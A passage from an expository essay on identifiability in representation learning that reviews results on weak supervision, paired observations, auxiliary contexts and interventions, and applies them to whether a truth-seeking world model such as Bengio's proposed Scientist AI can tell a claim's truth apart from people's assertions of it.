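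The 864 models also showed a strong correlation between consistency and restrictiveness, though the supervision guaranteed only one or the other. Shu and colleagues attribute the correlation to the models' inductive bias but leave open why it is so strong. They think it led earlier researchers to believe, wrongly, that labels for one factor are enough to disentangle it. If such labels work in one experiment, they may therefore still fail with a different kind of model or data.

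Models trained with pairs or rankings for every factor consistently scored high on disentanglement, and on some measures they scored higher than models trained with full labels.

### How few labels are enough in practice

The guarantee for restricted labelling assumes the learner knows the whole joint distribution of images and labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) studied learning when labels are scarce. They trained over 52,000 models on four sets of images, with labels for only 100 or 1,000 images. A hundred images made up between 0.01 and 0.5 percent of a set.

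One use for the labels was to choose among models trained without any. This addresses a problem from the 2019 study, where nobody could tell the good models from the bad. Two common disentanglement metrics, computed on 100 labelled images, ranked the models reliably enough to pick good ones. The other use was to train on most of the labels, by adding a term to the objective that ties each latent variable to its factor. In 70.5 percent of trials with 100 labels, this did better than using the labels only for selection. On photographs of toys, networks trained on the labelled images alone did worse than those that also learned from unlabelled images.

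Locatello and colleagues also degraded the labels to imitate a person annotating quickly. Grouping each factor's values into at most five bins did little harm, as did giving each label a 10 percent chance of being random. Labelling only two of the factors did more harm. With 100 such labels, training on them was no better than using them to select a model, and training regained its advantage only with 1,000. They advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely. This agrees with the calculus, in which supervising one factor can leave the rest unresolved.

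The study is good evidence that a little supervision helps a lot with these models and images, but it is not a guarantee. Infinitely many models agree with any hundred labels, so the method also depends on the autoencoders' tendency to produce some good candidates. The study also used only random label errors. An annotator who consistently judged red objects to be larger than they are would tie size to colour, and more labels from the same annotator would reinforce the mistake.

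### Pairs that share an unknown set of factors

Two nearby frames of a robot-arm video may differ only in the position of one joint and the lighting, with no record of which factors changed. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves that such pairs can be enough to recover the latent factors.

Their model first draws *d* independent factors *z = (z₁, …, z_d)* and a random set *S* of *d − k* factors that the two images will share. It then makes a second list of factors *z′*:

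*z′ᵢ = zᵢ if i is in S, and a fresh draw from the same distribution if not*

The observations are *x₁ = g(z)* and *x₂ = g(z′)*. The learner sees only *x₁* and *x₂*. The theorem has these conditions:

- The factors have continuous distributions.
- The number *k* of redrawn factors is fixed, and the learner knows it.
- For every factor *i*, two independent draws of the shared set have some chance of overlapping in *i* alone.
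- The function *g* is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.

Given unlimited pairs, every model that meets the same conditions and matches the distribution of the pairs recovers the true factors, though possibly in a different order and with each factor rescaled separately.

The two programs that drew discs in the previous section show why this works. Suppose two pictures differ in the disc's size but not its brightness. Only one latent changes in the first program, but both change in the second, whose latents are rotated by 45 degrees. Knowing that only one factor changed is therefore enough to reject the second program, even without knowing which factor it was.

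The condition on overlaps prevents factors from always being shared or redrawn together. Suppose that pictures have four factors (size, brightness, horizontal position and vertical position) and that two are redrawn between the pictures in each pair. If every pair shares either size and brightness or both positions, a learner can separate appearance from position but may still mix size with brightness. If some pairs also share size and horizontal position, the learner can isolate size, because it is the only factor that those pairs and the pairs sharing size and brightness have in common. The proof likewise separates the factors in each shared set from those outside it, then uses the overlaps between sets to isolate each factor.

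Compared with match pairing, this theorem needs much less information about each pair, but it assumes independent factors, which Shu and colleagues do not. In practice, *k* is often unknown and varies from pair to pair, so Locatello and colleagues designed a version of β-VAE that estimates what changed:

1. For each latent *i*, the algorithm computes *δᵢ*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distributions for the two images, which measures how different they are.
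2. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest values, *τ = ½(max δᵢ + min δᵢ)*.
3. It treats latents below the threshold as shared, and replaces their two distributions with an average.
4. It trains the encoder and decoder to reconstruct both images with the usual β-VAE objective.

For example, if the divergences were 0.1, 0.2, 2.9 and 4.1, the threshold would be 2.1 and the algorithm would average the first two latents. An averaged latent has the same value for both images, so the encoder has to put any difference between the images into the other latents. The threshold relies on the assumption that at least one factor stayed the same.

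The experiments covered five sets of images, including photographs of a real robot arm, and compared 6,000 weakly supervised models with 9,000 unsupervised ones. The adaptive method clearly outperformed the unsupervised methods. It remained competitive even when the researchers chose the unsupervised models using full labels and the adaptive ones using only the reconstruction error on pairs. It worked better when fewer factors changed between the paired images.

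Specifying which factor had changed generally helped an algorithm when that was the only change. When other factors had also changed, this correct but incomplete information made an older method perform much worse, because the method assumed that only the specified factor had changed.

The researchers also trained over a million classifiers on the learned representations. In one test, a classifier might learn to recognise shapes from red objects only and then have to recognise them in other colours. Accuracy usually fell but stayed well above what guessing from how common each shape was would achieve. More disentangled representations tended to do better. On a visual reasoning test, disentanglement helped only when there were few training examples.

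The researchers made the pairs by redrawing factors in existing data sets, so these results show that the method works when pairs actually share factors. The factors in those sets took discrete values, which the theorem does not cover. Locatello and colleagues left the harder case of real data with unrecorded factors for future work.

### Contexts that change the distribution of the factors

A third source of information is a variable that accompanies each observation, such as the time of a recording, a class label or the previous observation. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, call it *u* and assume that the factors are independent once *u* is known:

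*p(z|u) = p(z₁|u) × … × p(z_n|u)*

The observation is *x = f(z) + ε*, where *ε* is independent noise. The function *f* can be arbitrarily complicated but must be *injective*, so that different factor values never give the same result. It must also stay the same in every context, while the distributions of the factors vary.

In the disc example, variation between batches of pictures lets the learner rule out the program with rotated latents. Suppose size and brightness both have variance 1 in one batch, while in another size has variance 4 and brightness still has variance 1. The rotated latents are independent in the first batch, but in the second their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are not independent.

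Some kinds of variation don't help. If only the means of size and brightness change between batches, the rotated latents remain independent in every batch, and Khemakhem and colleagues prove that no number of such batches can separate Gaussian factors. Changing the variances doesn't help either if they always stay equal to each other.

The general theorem covers factors whose distributions belong to the *exponential family*, a large class that includes the Gaussian. Each factor has *m* statistics *Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ)*, and the context sets a weight *λᵢⱼ(u)* for each. For a Gaussian factor whose mean and variance both vary, the statistics are *z* and *z²*, so *m* is 2. After removing the noise, the difference between the log densities of the same observation in two contexts is

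*log p(x|u) − log p(x|u₀) = Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) (λᵢⱼ(u) − λᵢⱼ(u₀)) + constant*

where the constant does not depend on *x*. The unknown function *f* affects both densities in the same way, so its contribution cancels. What remains is a linear equation in the *nm* statistics. Solving for all of them takes *nm* independent equations and therefore *nm* + 1 distinct contexts, including *u₀*. Five Gaussian factors with varying means and variances need eleven contexts, and five whose variances alone change need six. The weights also have to vary in *nm* linearly independent ways, which happens almost surely if they vary randomly and separately.

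This determines the statistics up to a linear transformation. Under further conditions on smoothness and on the statistics, the transformation can only reorder the factors, so each factor is known up to its own rescaling.

Khemakhem and colleagues used the theorem to build iVAE, a variational autoencoder whose prior depends on *u*. In a simulation with five factors and 40 contexts, the average correlation between its latents and the true factors was above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two of its variants failed to recover the factors. They also applied iVAE to brain scans to infer which parts of the hippocampal region influence each other. Two of the inferred links contradicted the known anatomy if interpreted as direct connections, but both matched indirect influences.

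The published paper claimed that the theorem also covers discrete observations, such as words. The researchers later found an error in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim, although their experiments suggested that recovery is possible in such cases.

The context can also be one of the factors. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) uses observable factors to help recover the hidden ones. Its theorem assumes that the mapping from factors to data preserves volume, and shows that the hidden factors can be recovered in groups.

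### Interventions and changing environments

The factors behind real data often depend on one another. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports a study of 4,260 models in which existing methods mixed up correlated factors. Very few labels were enough to realign the latents afterwards.

Factors can also be dependent because one causes another, as altitude affects temperature. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover both the factors and the causal relations between them, usually by comparing several environments, some of which may involve an *intervention* on a factor. A *perfect* intervention cuts the factor off from its causes, as a thermostat does for the temperature in a mountain hut. A *soft* intervention changes how the factor responds to its causes without cutting it off. For example, a heatwave warms the whole mountain but leaves the summit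 colder than the valley.

*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes a basic result from 2023. If the causal relations and the mapping to the data are linear, one perfect intervention on each factor is sufficient to recover the factors and, in the worst case, necessary. Twenty factors would then require twenty interventions, which can be expensive if each one is a laboratory experiment.

The number of environments needed falls sharply if each intervention can affect several factors. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that it then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of factors. For any two factors, there must be an environment with an intervention on the first but not the second, and another with the reverse. Six environments are enough for twenty factors, because each factor can be intervened on in a different set of three environments, and there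 are twenty such sets. The learner also needs data without interventions, and data in which the random variation of each factor has changed by a different ratio. The learner does not need to know which factors any intervention affected.

Lee and colleagues go beyond most of this literature by proving guarantees for a limited amount of data. But their mapping from factors to data is linear and has no noise, which makes it far simpler than the relation between a scene and a photograph.

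Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, allow nonlinear mappings and soft interventions on several unknown factors at once. They assume that each factor is a nonlinear function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, the amount of which may also vary. If the environments differ enough, their theorem shows that the complete causal graph can be recovered. Each factor can also be recovered, though it may remain mixed with any of its direct causes that also directly cause everything the factor itself causes.

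Suppose that altitude affects temperature and there are no other factors. The theorem then recovers altitude without mixing in temperature, but the factor it recovers for temperature may be a blend of both. Even in this small case, the version of the theorem with constant noise requires eight sufficiently different environments. Ng and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations.

Environments help only if the model limits what can differ between them. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) applies this condition to both the causal mechanisms and the map from factors to measurements. If every environment had its own unknown camera that could distort the picture in any way, each would be a separate unsupervised problem to which the 2019 theorem would apply.

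Real data will rarely meet any of these conditions exactly. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) points out that some identifiability results fail under arbitrarily small departures from their assumptions. It also proves that independent factors remain approximately recoverable when their mapping to the data nearly preserves small distances.

### The factors must be visible in the observation

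Most of these theorems assume that a perfect observer could work out the factors from a single observation. Shu and colleagues state this outright, and it is also explicit in the theorems on pairs and interventions when they require an invertible mapping. Khemakhem and colleagues allow noise to obscure the factors, so the learner recovers a probability distribution over their values. But they still require that, without the noise, each observation would correspond to exactly one set of factor values.

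The assumption is natural for the pictures in these experiments, since an object's size and colour are visible. It fails for a photograph of a sealed box, which looks the same whatever the box contains. With labels for some of the boxes, we could estimate how often boxes are full, but not tell whether the next one is. Pairs would not help either, because photographs of the box before and after someone emptied it would be identical.

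*Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) uses a weaker version of the assumption. It calls a mapping *weakly injective* if observations determine the factors uniquely in at least some small region, and if observations with infinitely many explanations are negligibly rare. This tolerates some ambiguity but still excludes the sealed box, since no photograph of it determines the weight of its contents. Similarly, a safety data sheet can have the same wording whether or not compound C is safe.

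## What the theorem does and does not imply for truth and assertion

Locatello and colleagues proved their theorem for factors that are continuous, independent and never observed. Truth and belief do not fit this description. Whether compound C is safe is a yes-or-no question, people's beliefs about it depend partly on the answer, and their statements are on record. The theorem therefore does not imply that a world model must confuse truth with assertion. But the model still faces a simpler obstacle, because it has to learn how belief depends on truth and the records do not show this.

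| Condition | In the 2019 theorem | For truth and assertion | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of variable | Continuous | True or false | The infinite family of rotations disappears |
| Relation between variables | Independent | Belief depends on truth | Theorem 1 does not apply, but dependence alone does not separate the two |
| What the learner observes | None of the factors | The statement, and a sincere speaker's belief with it | Belief largely keeps its meaning, but truth may not |
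| Can an observation reveal the factors? | Not required, though most recovery theorems require it | Often not, because a false statement can read like a true one | Most recovery theorems do not apply directly |

### Yes-or-no variables

The theorem produces equivalent models by rotating continuous factors by any of infinitely many angles. A true-or-false variable has no intermediate values, so it cannot be rotated this way. Two such variables have four joint states, which can be rearranged in only 24 ways.

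To copy the theorem's method, a rearrangement must also preserve the joint distribution, so it can only exchange equally probable states. If truth and belief were independent fair coins, all 24 rearrangements would qualify. One of them would replace "the claim is true" with "the belief is correct", which would also be a fair coin independent of belief. But suppose that 70 percent of claims are true, and that people judge 90 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false claims correctly. Then 63 percent of claims are true and believed, 7 percent are true and disbelieved, 3 percent are false and believed, and 27 percent are false and disbelieved. No two of these percentages are equal, so only the rearrangement that changes nothing preserves the distribution.

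This argument applies to variables that stand for particular statements, like the true-or-false variables in the system that Bengio and colleagues propose. A neural network that estimates their probabilities still works internally with long lists of real numbers. If the next step in the network is linear, rotating such a list and applying the opposite rotation to that step's weights leaves every output unchanged. The individual numbers therefore need not mean anything by themselves. This makes it harder to find a truth variable inside a network, but it does not affect whether the network's answer about compound C is right.

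Yes-or-no variables have their own ambiguity, because the data may not show which value is which. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, study models that sort observations into a known number of hidden classes. The classes can always exchange names without changing the distribution of the data. The paper still counts a model as identifiable if this is the only ambiguity, because it rarely matters in practice. Swapping the names does no harm when a biologist has sorted bacteria into two unnamed groups, but it makes every correct answer wrong when the classes are "true" and "false".

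A model with a finite number of states can still have infinitely many equivalent models, because the probabilities of those states are continuous. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no observations. It has 14 parameters, but the distributions it can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings fit the same data. This happens even though the distribution of the observations has 15 dimensions, more than the number of parameters.

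### Dependence, observation and missing information

Truth and belief depend on each other, but the difficulty remains because independent variables can often describe the same situation. One variable can record whether a claim is true, and another whether people are wrong about it. If people are wrong equally often about true and false claims, these variables are independent, and together they determine what people believe. A learner that sees only the beliefs still has to separate two independent hidden factors.

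The theorem also assumes that the learner observes none of the factors, but text reveals some of them. A safety data sheet shows what the manufacturer stated and, if the manufacturer is sincere, what it believes. A model that mixed this belief with something else would mispredict the records, so complete entanglement is impossible when speakers are sincere. But the variable labelled "compound C is safe" could still acquire a different meaning while the belief variable keeps its own.

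Text is also worse than pictures because it may lack the information a learner needs. A learner that has mixed up the size and brightness of a disc still has all the information about both, and a few labels can show it how to undo the mixing. The documents about compound C, like the photograph of the sealed box, may not contain the answer. Even someone who knew exactly how reliable every author was could often give only a probability.

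That uncertainty is not a fault. A forecaster can understand what rain is and still give it a 70 percent chance. But to calculate correctly how likely a claim is to be true given that someone asserted it, a model needs to account for how often speakers assert true claims and how often they assert false ones.

### Three models of the same speakers

The following example is invented, and its numbers come from no study. Some speakers consider a long list of claims and sincerely assert the ones they believe, which are 66 percent of the total. Let *T* be 1 if a claim is true and *B* be 1 if the speakers believe it. Then

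*P(B=1) = P(T=1) · P(B=1|T=1) + P(T=0) · P(B=1|T=0) = 0.66*

This single equation has three unknowns: the share of claims that are true, the share of true claims that speakers believe, and the share of false claims that they believe. At least three different models satisfy it.

- In Model 1, 70 percent of claims are true, and beliefs are right 90 percent of the time.
- In Model 2, beliefs are always right, so 66 percent of claims are true.
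- In Model 3, 30 percent of claims are true, and beliefs are wrong 90 percent of the time.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Share of true claims that speakers believe | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Share of false claims that speakers believe | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Share of claims that speakers assert | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Probability that an asserted claim is true | 0.955 | 1 | 0.045 |
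| Probability that an unasserted claim is true | 0.206 | 0 | 0.794 |

In Model 1, for example, claims that are both true and asserted make up 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the total, so the share of asserted claims that are true is 0.63/0.66, or 0.955. All three models fit the records equally well, as do infinitely many others, and a million more claims of the same kind would not change that. If speakers believed 66 percent of both true and false claims, any share of true claims would fit.

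The theorem's construction does not produce any of these models, because it keeps the distribution of the latent variables the same. In these models, the share of true claims changes, and a change in the speakers' reliability compensates for it. The theorem describes one way to build equivalent models, so others may exist even where it does not apply.

Model 3 is Model 1 with true and false exchanged. It is absurd as an account of everyday beliefs, since people who were wrong about nearly everything would not survive for long. That is a good reason to reject Model 3, but it does not come from the list of assertions.

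*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) analyses the similar problem of inferring what people want from what they do. It describes a person by a reward function *R*, which represents the person's wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes any irrationality. An observer who knows all of the person's behaviour still knows only *p(R)*, and for every reward function, some planner produces that behaviour.

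They argue that the usual response, preferring the simplest explanation, does not help. They define the simplest explanation as the pair that the shortest computer program can produce. Any pair that explains the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs are about that simple. One describes a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what he or she does, much as Model 2 describes speakers who are right about everything they say. Every reasonable pair also has a counterpart of similar complexity in which the person wants the opposite but plans to get the opposite of what he or she wants. The two reversals cancel, as they do in Model 3.

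Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that simplicity depends on the choice of programming language, and that some contrived languages would favour the right answer. Their problem is also harder than this one in an important respect. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about people's values or rationality that no observation can supply, whereas a laboratory can test whether compound C is safe.

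### An instrument with known accuracy

Suppose an instrument can check each claim and is right 95 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A positive reading indicates that the claim is true. Suppose also that, given whether a claim is true, the instrument's readings are independent of what people believe about it.

| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted, positive reading | 0.600 | 0.627 | 0.060 |
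| Asserted, negative reading | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.600 |
| Not asserted, positive reading | 0.080 | 0.017 | 0.260 |
| Not asserted, negative reading | 0.260 | 0.323 | 0.080 |

The three models now make different predictions. Model 3 would fail almost immediately. The predictions of Models 1 and 2 are closer, but if Model 1 is correct, testing a hundred claims would typically shift the odds in its favour over Model 2 by a factor of about 2,000.

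The instrument does more than select from a list of three. Among asserted claims, the share of positive readings is

*P(positive|B=1) = 0.05 + 0.90 · P(T=1|B=1)*

If 90.9 percent of the readings on asserted claims are positive, the probability that an asserted claim is true must be 0.955. The same calculation for unasserted claims gives 0.206. These two probabilities and the 66 percent assertion rate determine everything in Model 1, including how reliable the speakers are. A model can then apply what it has learned to claims nobody has tested, as long as the speakers are equally reliable about those.

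All of this depends on knowing the instrument's accuracy. Suppose instead that the model has to learn the accuracy from the data, separately for asserted and unasserted claims. If Model 1 is correct, the instrument will give positive readings for 0.600/0.66 = 0.909 of asserted claims and 0.080/0.34 = 0.235 of unasserted ones. Model 2 can fit these rates exactly by treating every asserted claim as true and every unasserted claim as false, with an instrument that detects 90.9 percent of truths and wrongly approves 23.5 percent of falsehoods. Model 3 fits again too, with an instrument that is wrong 95 percent of the time.

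The readings are the same in both cases. They can reveal the speakers' errors only if something other than the speakers' agreement establishes how accurate the instrument is. This is why the definition of an anchor record requires its link to the truth to be fixed in advance.

### Several independent speakers

Reports from three sources of unknown accuracy are sometimes enough to work out how accurate each source is, but reports from two are not. If each claim is either true or false and the sources err independently, each source adds two unknowns, which are how often it affirms true claims and how often it affirms false ones. The share of claims that are true is one more unknown. Two sources therefore give five unknowns but only three independent frequencies in the data, while three sources give seven of each.

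Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a solution, but Allman and colleagues use a theorem by Joseph Kruskal to show that there generally is one when three observed variables are independent given the hidden class. The data then determine the model's parameters up to a swap of the classes, except for special parameter values that have probability zero. If three speakers err independently, we can therefore infer how accurate each one is from their assertions alone, without any instrument or direct labels. This means that learning truth from assertions alone is sometimes possible.

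The classes still need to be labelled correctly. Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate the accuracy of several diagnostic tests without a perfect test to compare them with. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, solve it by requiring every test to be at least as likely to be positive in people with the disease as in people without it. The corresponding assumption for speakers, that they do no worse than chance, excludes Model 3 but not Model 2.

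Independent errors are a more demanding assumption. Suppose three authors copied the manufacturer's verdicts on a thousand compounds, each occasionally copying one wrongly. Their errors are independent given what the manufacturer wrote, but not given whether the compounds are safe, because all three repeat any mistakes the manufacturer made. The method then accurately recovers the manufacturer's verdicts, and nothing in the calculation shows whether the class it found is "safe" or "safe according to the manufacturer".

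With more sources, the data can sometimes show that an assumption of independence is false, but not reliably. Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated four diagnostic tests, two of which tended to make the same errors in people with the disease. They created 504,000 data sets, covering 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, accuracy and correlation, and analysed them as if all four tests were independent. Three common checks detected a problem with the model in 64.5 to 74.3 percent of cases. But the plots that researchers use to locate the problem identified the correlated pair in only 12.1 percent of cases, and in 64.9 percent they pointed to the other two tests, which were independent.

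The mistaken analysis also tended to overestimate the share of disease cases that the correlated tests detected, with a median error of 9.4 percentage points. Speakers who repeat one another's mistakes could seem more reliable than they are for the same reason. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, note that researchers often cannot tell whether their tests are dependent in this way. Those researchers at least know how the tests work, while a model that learns from text also has to infer who copied whom.

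### Bayesian inference without identifiability

A Bayesian can calculate a posterior for the three models even though the assertions do not identify them. Lee and Gustafson (2024), in *Issues of parameterization and computation for posterior inference in partially identified models*, call a model *partially identified* when the data cannot determine all its parameters but still support some useful conclusions. They recommend separating the parameters, where possible, into *φ*, which enough data will determine, and *λ*, which contains the rest. The distribution of the data depends only on *φ*.

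Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, states the consequence for Bayesian inference. For any data *D*,

*P(λ|φ, D) = P(λ|φ)*

Given *φ*, the data do not change the probabilities that the prior assigns to *λ*. In the example with the three models, *φ* is the share of claims that speakers assert, and *λ* describes how reliable the speakers are.

Gustafson's main example is an HIV survey in which 699 people tested negative, 52 tested positive, and the results of 36 others were missing. If the people with missing results might differ from the rest in any way, between 6.6 and 11.2 percent of the sample could have had the virus. With a neutral prior, the posterior for the proportion of positives among the missing results is flat from 0 to 1. It would stay flat even if the survey covered a million people, because more data would determine how many results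 are missing but not what they were.

In the long run, the data determine a range and the prior determines the probabilities within it. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) proves a general version of this result. The range, called the *identified set*, contains every value compatible with both the data and the model's assumptions.

The data can also constrain *λ* indirectly. Gustafson points out that in many models the value of *φ* limits the possible values of *λ*. Suppose we know from another source that the speakers believe at least 85 percent of true claims and at most 15 percent of false ones. Since they assert 66 percent of all claims, the probability that an asserted claim is true must then lie between 0.909 and 1. This excludes Model 3 but not Models 1 and 2. A rough but justified assumption about reliability can therefore be very informative,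 even if it does not identify the model.

Priors can sometimes do more than this. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that a prior can identify a parameter in the Bayesian sense, without fixing its value in advance, even when the parameter is unidentified in the ordinary sense. Such a prior has to relate the parameter to quantities that the data do determine. The conclusion is then only as reliable as that relation, which may not be testable with the data.

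For this reason some statisticians keep the two kinds of knowledge apart. *Bayesian Inference and Partial Identification in Multi-Treatment Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2021) recommends the division into *φ* and *λ* because it separates how well a model fits from assumptions that the data cannot test. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) takes another approach and calculates a posterior for the identified set itself. A model using this approach would report only that the probability lies between 0.909 and 1.

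This second approach can also expose a false assumption. If the posterior gives a high probability to an empty identified set, no parameter values fit both the assumptions and the data. For example, an instrument that is 95 percent accurate and errs independently of belief cannot confirm more than 95 percent of asserted claims in the long run. If it kept confirming 98 percent, at least one of the assumptions about it must be wrong.

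### Averaging over equivalent models or keeping one

Return to the speakers before anyone has used the instrument. A Bayesian who considers the three models equally probable gives an asserted claim a probability of

*(0.955 + 1 + 0.045)/3 = 0.667*

A learner that keeps only the simplest model will choose Model 2, which needs no error rates, and give the claim a probability of 1. This learner and the Bayesian both fit the same records perfectly, but only the Bayesian's answer still reflects the possibility that the speakers are unreliable.

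The difference matters most when new evidence arrives. Suppose the instrument, which is known to be 95 percent accurate, gives a negative reading for a claim that the speakers assert. The Bayesian's probability that the claim is true falls from 0.667 to 0.095. A positive reading would have raised it to 0.974. The other learner's probability stays at 1 in either case, because in Model 2 an asserted claim cannot be false and a negative reading must be an error. Enough negative readings would show that Model 2 fits badly, but this learner has no other model.

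Averaging expresses uncertainty about which model is right, but 0.667 is not a measured frequency, and a different prior would have given a different number. Bayesian intervals have a similar weakness. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes Moon and Schorfheide's result that such intervals can lie inside the identified set, leaving out values that the data do not exclude. In the HIV survey, a 95 percent interval based on unlimited data would omit a twentieth of the possible range, although neither the data nor the flat prior gives a reason to exclude that part.

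The weights of the models can also shift for reasons that have little to do with the question. If all the models predict the data equally well, as the three models here do, their relative weights never change. But Gustafson also compared two models of the HIV survey, one in which the missing people might differ from the rest and one in which they do not. No amount of data of this kind can test that difference, yet the data raised the second model's weight from 0.5 to 0.789.

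The weight changed because the two priors assigned different probabilities to the number of missing results. The first made a small number unlikely, while the second made all numbers equally likely. Only 4.6 percent of results were missing, which favoured the second. The new weight therefore reflects how many results were missing and gives no information about whether the people without results were more likely to have HIV.

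Another of Gustafson's examples resembles the choice between Models 1 and 2. A researcher wants to know how much an exposure raises the risk of a disease, but the only data on who has the disease are recorded diagnoses, which may be wrong. One model allows for wrong diagnoses for up to 15 percent of people with the disease and up to 15 percent of people without it. The other assumes the diagnoses are perfect, just as Model 2 assumes beliefs are perfect. Each model starts with a weight of 0.5.

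Even unlimited data cannot reduce the weight of the perfect-records model below 0.416, but they can sometimes bring it close to 1. This can happen when hardly anyone in one group has a recorded diagnosis, because there cannot then be many false positives. Giving the perfect-records model half of the prior weight reduced the typical error of the estimates by 25 percent when the records were perfect in half of the cases, but increased it by 45 percent when they never were. Assuming that speakers are always right could similarly increase error when they are not, since assertions alone may never provide strong evidence against that assumption.

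Whether averaging protects a world model from this mistake depends on the prior weight of the alternatives. Equal weights were an arbitrary choice, and a prior that favours short descriptions would not assign them. If Model 2 were two bits shorter than each of the others, it would have four times the weight of either, and the average for an asserted claim would be 0.833. If it were ten bits shorter, the average would be 0.999, almost the same as using Model 2 alone. Bengio and colleagues train Scientist AI to approximate a posterior and suggest a prior of this type. For such a system, the alternatives to Model 2 will matter only if other evidence shows that speakers make mistakes, or if describing those mistakes takes very few extra bits.

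## The case that well-structured data is enough

Bengio and colleagues expect a large, carefully labelled data set to keep a model from assuming, as Model 2 does, that speakers are always right. They think measurements and proofs will expose many mistakes, and that the best explanation of everything people have written will be a world of facts that people perceive imperfectly. The variable for "compound C is safe" would then represent whether the compound is safe, even though nobody had tested most of the claims in the data.

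### The Predictor and the Explainer

The core of Scientist AI is the *Predictor*, a neural network that takes a statement *y* and some context *x* and returns a probability *Q(y|x)*. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

*P_n(y|x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)*

where *P₀* is the prior and *D_n* is a data set of *n* records. The prior covers causal models, each of which is a program that describes how the truth of every statement depends on the truth of others. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so training adjusts the Predictor to approximate it.

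A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes latent statements that might account for a query. For a mathematical conjecture, it might propose a sketch of a proof, and for the data sheet on compound C, "the manufacturer ran a two-year animal study" or "the manufacturer expects to lose money if the compound fails". The Explainer only proposes statements. The Predictor estimates how probable they are, and the system averages its answer over several sets of them. During training, the Explainer's proposals are also used to train the Predictor to judge statements that appear nowhere in the data.

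The design does not start from an existing language model, because the safety argument assumes that the Predictor has trained only on contextualized data.

### How contextualization rewrites the data

Contextualization marks each record as a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation must be a directly measured value, the output of an executed program, or a proven statement. Everything else is marked as a communication act by default.

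Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with the shape of the Earth. "The Earth orbits the Sun" appears in factual syntax. The Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s² is recorded as a statement made in the FAQ on the society's website in 2025. The claim itself becomes a latent hypothesis, and they expect the Predictor to give it a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

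Bayes' rule cannot condition on a contradiction, and ordinary text is full of contradictions. This format avoids the problem because even when two authors contradict each other, the records of what each one said are consistent. Repetition also does less damage. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that a thousand more declarations that the Earth is flat would teach the model more about the people who make them, without necessarily making the claim more probable. The format can also represent text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!". It can include moral claims too, though the proposal does not promise that the Predictor will converge on moral truth.

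However, a tag identifies a record's type but doesn't show whether its content is true, so an honest safety data sheet and a fraudulent one receive the same tag. The source and date may help the model learn which sources to trust, but only if it can check them against something else.

Most of that burden falls on the factual observations, which are harder to identify than the definition suggests. "The Earth orbits the Sun" is a conclusion from many measurements. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as another factual statement. Someone therefore has to decide when the evidence for a conclusion is strong enough to count it as factual.

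When Bengio appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host suggested a shortcut for an early version of the system. Language models could collect the verified facts, starting with statements that 99.9 percent of people would accept. Bengio endorsed the proposal as a whole, though he said the mathematical guarantees would probably not apply to such a system. Facts chosen this way would nearly all be correct, but they would include no examples of widespread false beliefs, so a model that took "true" to mean "almost everyone agrees" would fit them perfectly.

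### The truth of a claim as a required explanation

Whenever a communication act asserts *x*, the Explainer must include "*x* is true" among the latent statements that might explain it. Without this rule, the Predictor could learn what people write about compound C without estimating whether the compound is safe.

A simplified calculation shows what the rule contributes. Suppose the Predictor gives probability *p* to compound C being safe, and expects an author to call it safe with probability *a* if it is and *b* if it is not. The probability of the author's record is then

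*L = pa + (1 − p)b*

and its logarithm changes with *p* at the rate

*d(log L)/dp = (a − b)/L*

If *p* is 0.5, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, this rate is 0.6/0.6 = 1, so training on the record raises *p*. If *a* and *b* are equal, the author's opinion is uninformative, so training on the record doesn't change *p*.

Assertions can therefore train a variable about the world even in fields with no measurements. This matters because, as Bengio told 80,000 Hours, communication acts are usually the only data on what people want, or on history and society. But the Predictor also has to learn *a* and *b*. It could fit the same record by raising both, which means modelling the author as someone who calls most compounds safe. It could also swap true and false, as in Model 3. The rule guarantees that a variable labelled "compound C is safe" exists, but doesn't guarantee that the variable represents whether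 C is safe.

### Why facts might be the best explanation

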